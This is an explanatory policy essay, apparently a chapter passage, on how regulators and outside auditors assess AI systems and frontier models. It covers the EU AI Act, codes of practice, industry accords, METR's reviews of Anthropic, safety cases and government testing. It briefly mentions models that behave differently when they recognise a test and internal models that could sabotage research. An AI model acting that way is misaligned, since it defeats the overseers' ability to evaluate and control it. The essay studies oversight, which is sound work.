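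The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", but it let the cars continue on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply, and then issued recalls, according to Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026).

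An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). An authority that relied on crash rates would have had no reason to act, since none of the November incidents involved a crash. Withdrawing the whole permit would have taken cars with a good overall record off city streets.

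The case shows that an authority can act within days and stop one dangerous use while allowing others. It also shows that a software update alone is weak evidence that a fault is fixed. Waymo had changed its software to deal with construction zones, but about three months after the cars were due back on freeways, they drove into one again. The state had already imposed restrictions and required fixes after May, so it too had trusted a fix too much. If the cars had needed to pass independent tests with many different lane closures before they returned, testers might have found the remaining fault on a test track.

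The ban's effect on injuries is less clear. Some passengers will now travel on the freeway with human drivers, who crash more often on average, but the crash figures do not separate freeways from city streets. A single case also cannot show how often an authority would act too late, and these incidents were easy to notice because police officers and construction workers were there.

The AI Act does not apply directly to cars, but it has a similar rule. If a system no longer meets the requirements, a notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate unless the provider corrects the problem. The body could, for example, restrict the stadium system to daytime use. Hiring programs have no such certificate, so a market surveillance authority would have to investigate and order a restriction. The authority could stop a program from ranking applicants for warehouse jobs and still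 allow it for office jobs, but only if someone had measured the program's errors separately for each kind of job.

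## What form of assessment suits general-purpose and frontier models?

The CV program does one task, so an assessor can measure how often it rejects qualified people. The language model it is built on can also write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack, and no single test covers all of that. For frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, assessing the developer along with the model probably makes more sense. An outside assessor with access to internal evidence would check the developer's argument that a model is safe, and recheck it as the model and its uses change. Some developers already allow such checks, but they largely set the terms.

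### Why the product method fits badly

Conformity assessment starts from what a product is for. An assessor can work out how people might misuse a lift or a hiring program, but a model that can do almost any written task has too many possible misuses to list.

One model also ends up in many products. If a thousand companies build high-risk systems on a model with a hidden bias, a thousand assessors might each have to find it, and only the model's developer can fix it at the source. Checking the model once would save work but could not replace the later assessments, because some faults are introduced after the model is built. The CV program's fault with career breaks, for example, came from the firm's own further training.

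The danger of a frontier model depends on what it is able to do, whatever the developer sells it for. Capability is hard to measure, so the AI Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while the same model trained on 20 trillion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²⁵. The extra text might add little to what the model can do, and a better training method could make the model trained with fewer operations more dangerous. The Commission can therefore designate models below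 the threshold.

A check before sale may also come too late, because developers use new models in their own research first and never sell some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An internal model could still do harm if it sabotaged research or if someone stole it. The Act covers a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so it may not cover a model that only its developer uses.

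### Documentation, risk assessment and a code

The EU AI Act does not require a CE mark for models. Since August 2025, every provider has had documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, explains how to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) presents the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework for assessing and limiting risks, and send the AI Office a report on each such model before release. The company must examine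 four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

The company must also have qualified outsiders test the model. It can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it finds nobody suitable after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires a provider to assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is more demanding than naming a compliance officer, but an outsider would still struggle to tell whether those people can stop a release.

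Following the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. In the recitals to the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council wrote that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A provider can still use the Code to show that it complies. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so no provider could get the presumption.

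In practice the difference may be small. The European Commission said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

### The AI Office as an assessor

The July amendments also gave the AI Office a role in assessing some systems before sale. Under the amended Article 75, the systems it supervises include those developed by the same company or group as the model they are built on. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

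If one of the Office's systems is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for that assessment. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can need such an assessment.

| System | Supervisor | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| CV program built on another company's model | National authority | The provider |
| CV program that a model developer builds on its own model | AI Office | The provider |
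| Emotion-recognition system that a model developer builds on its own model, with no harmonised standards available | AI Office | The AI Office, through a notified body |
| Medical device that a model developer builds on its own model | National authority | Whoever the device rules prescribe |

In the third case the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. This arrangement seems to remove the provider's power to choose a lenient assessor, which was one of the weaknesses of Gujarat's old audits. But the provider still pays the notified body directly.

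Few systems will need this procedure. A general chatbot is usually not high-risk, so it doesn't need this kind of assessment even if it runs on a frontier model. The European Parliament and Council made the risk assessments and audits under the EU's Digital Services Act the starting point for assessing AI built into a very large online platform.

The Office's powers over systems already on sale may therefore matter more. It can appoint outside experts and auditors, make a company's promises legally binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them. If a national authority asks it to look into a system, it must say within four months whether it will act. The amendments provide for the Office to have "adequate resources" but do not specify a budget or number of staff.

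### Who signed the Code, and what changed?

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice. The Commission's page lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also lists xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That gives even a company that plans to change little a reason to sign.

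The safety frameworks of that period were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries, with results from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%. Hardly any company set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept or a threshold at which it would pause development.

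*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 the year before to about 41, although the index had added companies and changed some of its questions. The seven companies that signed the whole Code averaged 49, compared with 34 for the five that signed none of it.

That gap is weak evidence for the Code. IBM scored 95, and without it the signatories' average falls to 42. Companies that were already open may also have been more willing to sign. Much of the documentation under the Code goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model, so a provider can comply fully and still score badly on public disclosure.

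Many of the Code's measures also predate it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared a draft of the Code with documents from over a dozen companies and found relevant passages from at least five of them for most of the safety measures. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers had promised to publish safety frameworks, and a Californian law has required large frontier developers to do so since January 2026.

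Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed of their kind, and the company did not present them as a response to EU law. It described the first, in 2025, as practice for possible future duties under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was grateful that the August 2026 edition contained a lot of information the company "did not have to disclose". For example, The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

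The Code may do more to preserve these practices than to create them. A developer can drop a voluntary report when competition gets tougher, but a signatory that stops reporting to the AI Office now risks a fine. Researchers could test this by comparing changes in signatories' frameworks with changes in Meta's after August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

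Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

On 3 December they agreed on dates, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its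 compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but that reveals little unless the company also discloses what the auditor may examine and publish.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping such pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on promises from 2023. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points, and 11 earned none for protecting their models from theft. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the new Accord binding.

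Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. In the text, which appears as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This support is to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could arguably keep the promise without changing anything.

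Other parts of the declaration are firmer. The developers that signed it commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which a rule about sales would not cover. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, still thinks the declaration is too weak.

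| Developer | Code of Practice | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of the three.

### What an outside reviewer found at Anthropic

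METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety reports. Its review of the August 2026 report shows what reviewers can find when they read more than the public version.

In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version that METR read expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure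 Anthropic was.

The omission matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since faster competitors could increase the danger, but the redactions mean that the public has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

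METR had much less access in two other reviews. One was a pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, whose terms METR (2026) describes. The other, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal report.

| METR's review | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
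|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

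A news report could describe all three as independent reviews, although the reviewers in the second case did not test a model. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

### Levels of audit access

Standard levels of access would let a buyer or regulator tell a ten-day test from months of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

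Supporters of deeper access argue that it helps auditors find more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that auditors who can only send questions to a model cannot examine its inner workings, retrain it to reveal hidden abilities, or read about how the developer built it. Deeper access is especially useful because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

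The main objection is security, because every outsider who can copy a frontier model is another person it could be stolen from. Developers can reduce this risk by letting auditors work only on the company's own computers, but then the company controls the auditors' equipment. METR's unpaid work avoids the conflict over fees that distorted audits in Gujarat, but a reviewer who embarrasses a company might still not be allowed back.

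METR tried this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deep access therefore does not always lead to heavy redaction, though all four companies volunteered.

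### Safety cases

Auditors need a claim to check, and a safety case provides one. California already asks driverless-car companies for such an argument. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that an AI developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Controls such as filters and monitoring would stop it.
- The model could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to.
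- Other AI systems, which have earned trust, judge it to be safe.

Supporters like this method because it suits models without a fixed purpose. The developer has to explain why this model is safe in the way it is actually used, including inside the company, and critics can challenge each step of that explanation.

Suppose a developer argues that its filters catch 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. If 2% of such requests come through a channel without filters, the developer catches only 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 97% of them, so it misses 3% rather than 1%. A reviewer could find this gap by asking where the filters run, without testing them. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats are a real example of such a gap.

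The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want them to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people preparing it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe.

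In 2025, Anthropic published something close to a safety case, a written argument that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low but not negligible, along with an internal review and an outside one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the reviewers saw drafts with and without redactions, so they could judge what the public version left out.

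Reviews may also improve the developer's argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's February 2026 report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the report, and the August edition did estimate the speed-up. The review was not the only reason for this change, since the acceleration was also becoming harder to ignore, but a check of documents alone can lead to this kind of revision.

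### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators to check whether developers achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

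Its supporters argue that private organisations can hire specialists and revise their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. One objection is that developers would choose lenient verifiers. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord shared three verifiers equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its business. Random assignment, which worked in Gujarat, would remove much of the pressure on verifiers to be lenient.

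SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if a designated private organisation certified their models, but it did not pass that year. Notified bodies are the closest working example of such organisations, but they check products against requirements that legislators have already written. Private certifiers of AI models would have to work out for themselves which evidence shows that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

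### Government testing before release

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI. Under such a rule, a public laboratory would test each new model for dangerous abilities, and the developer could not release the model until the laboratory had finished its tests or approved the model.

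Government testers do not depend on developers for fees, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor should have. In late 2024, US and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The companies had agreed to these tests, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a government tester wanted to block a release and the developer objected.

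Laboratories could lack the capacity to test every update. Suppose a laboratory has three teams and each test takes a team four weeks, so it can complete 39 tests a year. If six developers each release an update every month, the laboratory has to let 33 of the 72 updates through untested or make developers wait. It could concentrate on models that are much more capable than their predecessors, but someone would have to decide which models those are, and the developer knows the most about how capable its model is.

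A test before release also misses models that stay inside the company. Legislators could require the test before a developer starts using a model widely in its own research, but inspectors would need a way to find out that the model exists. Auditors with continuing access would be more likely to notice it. Government testers could concentrate on the safety case's claims about weapons and cyberattacks, while the auditors checked the rest.
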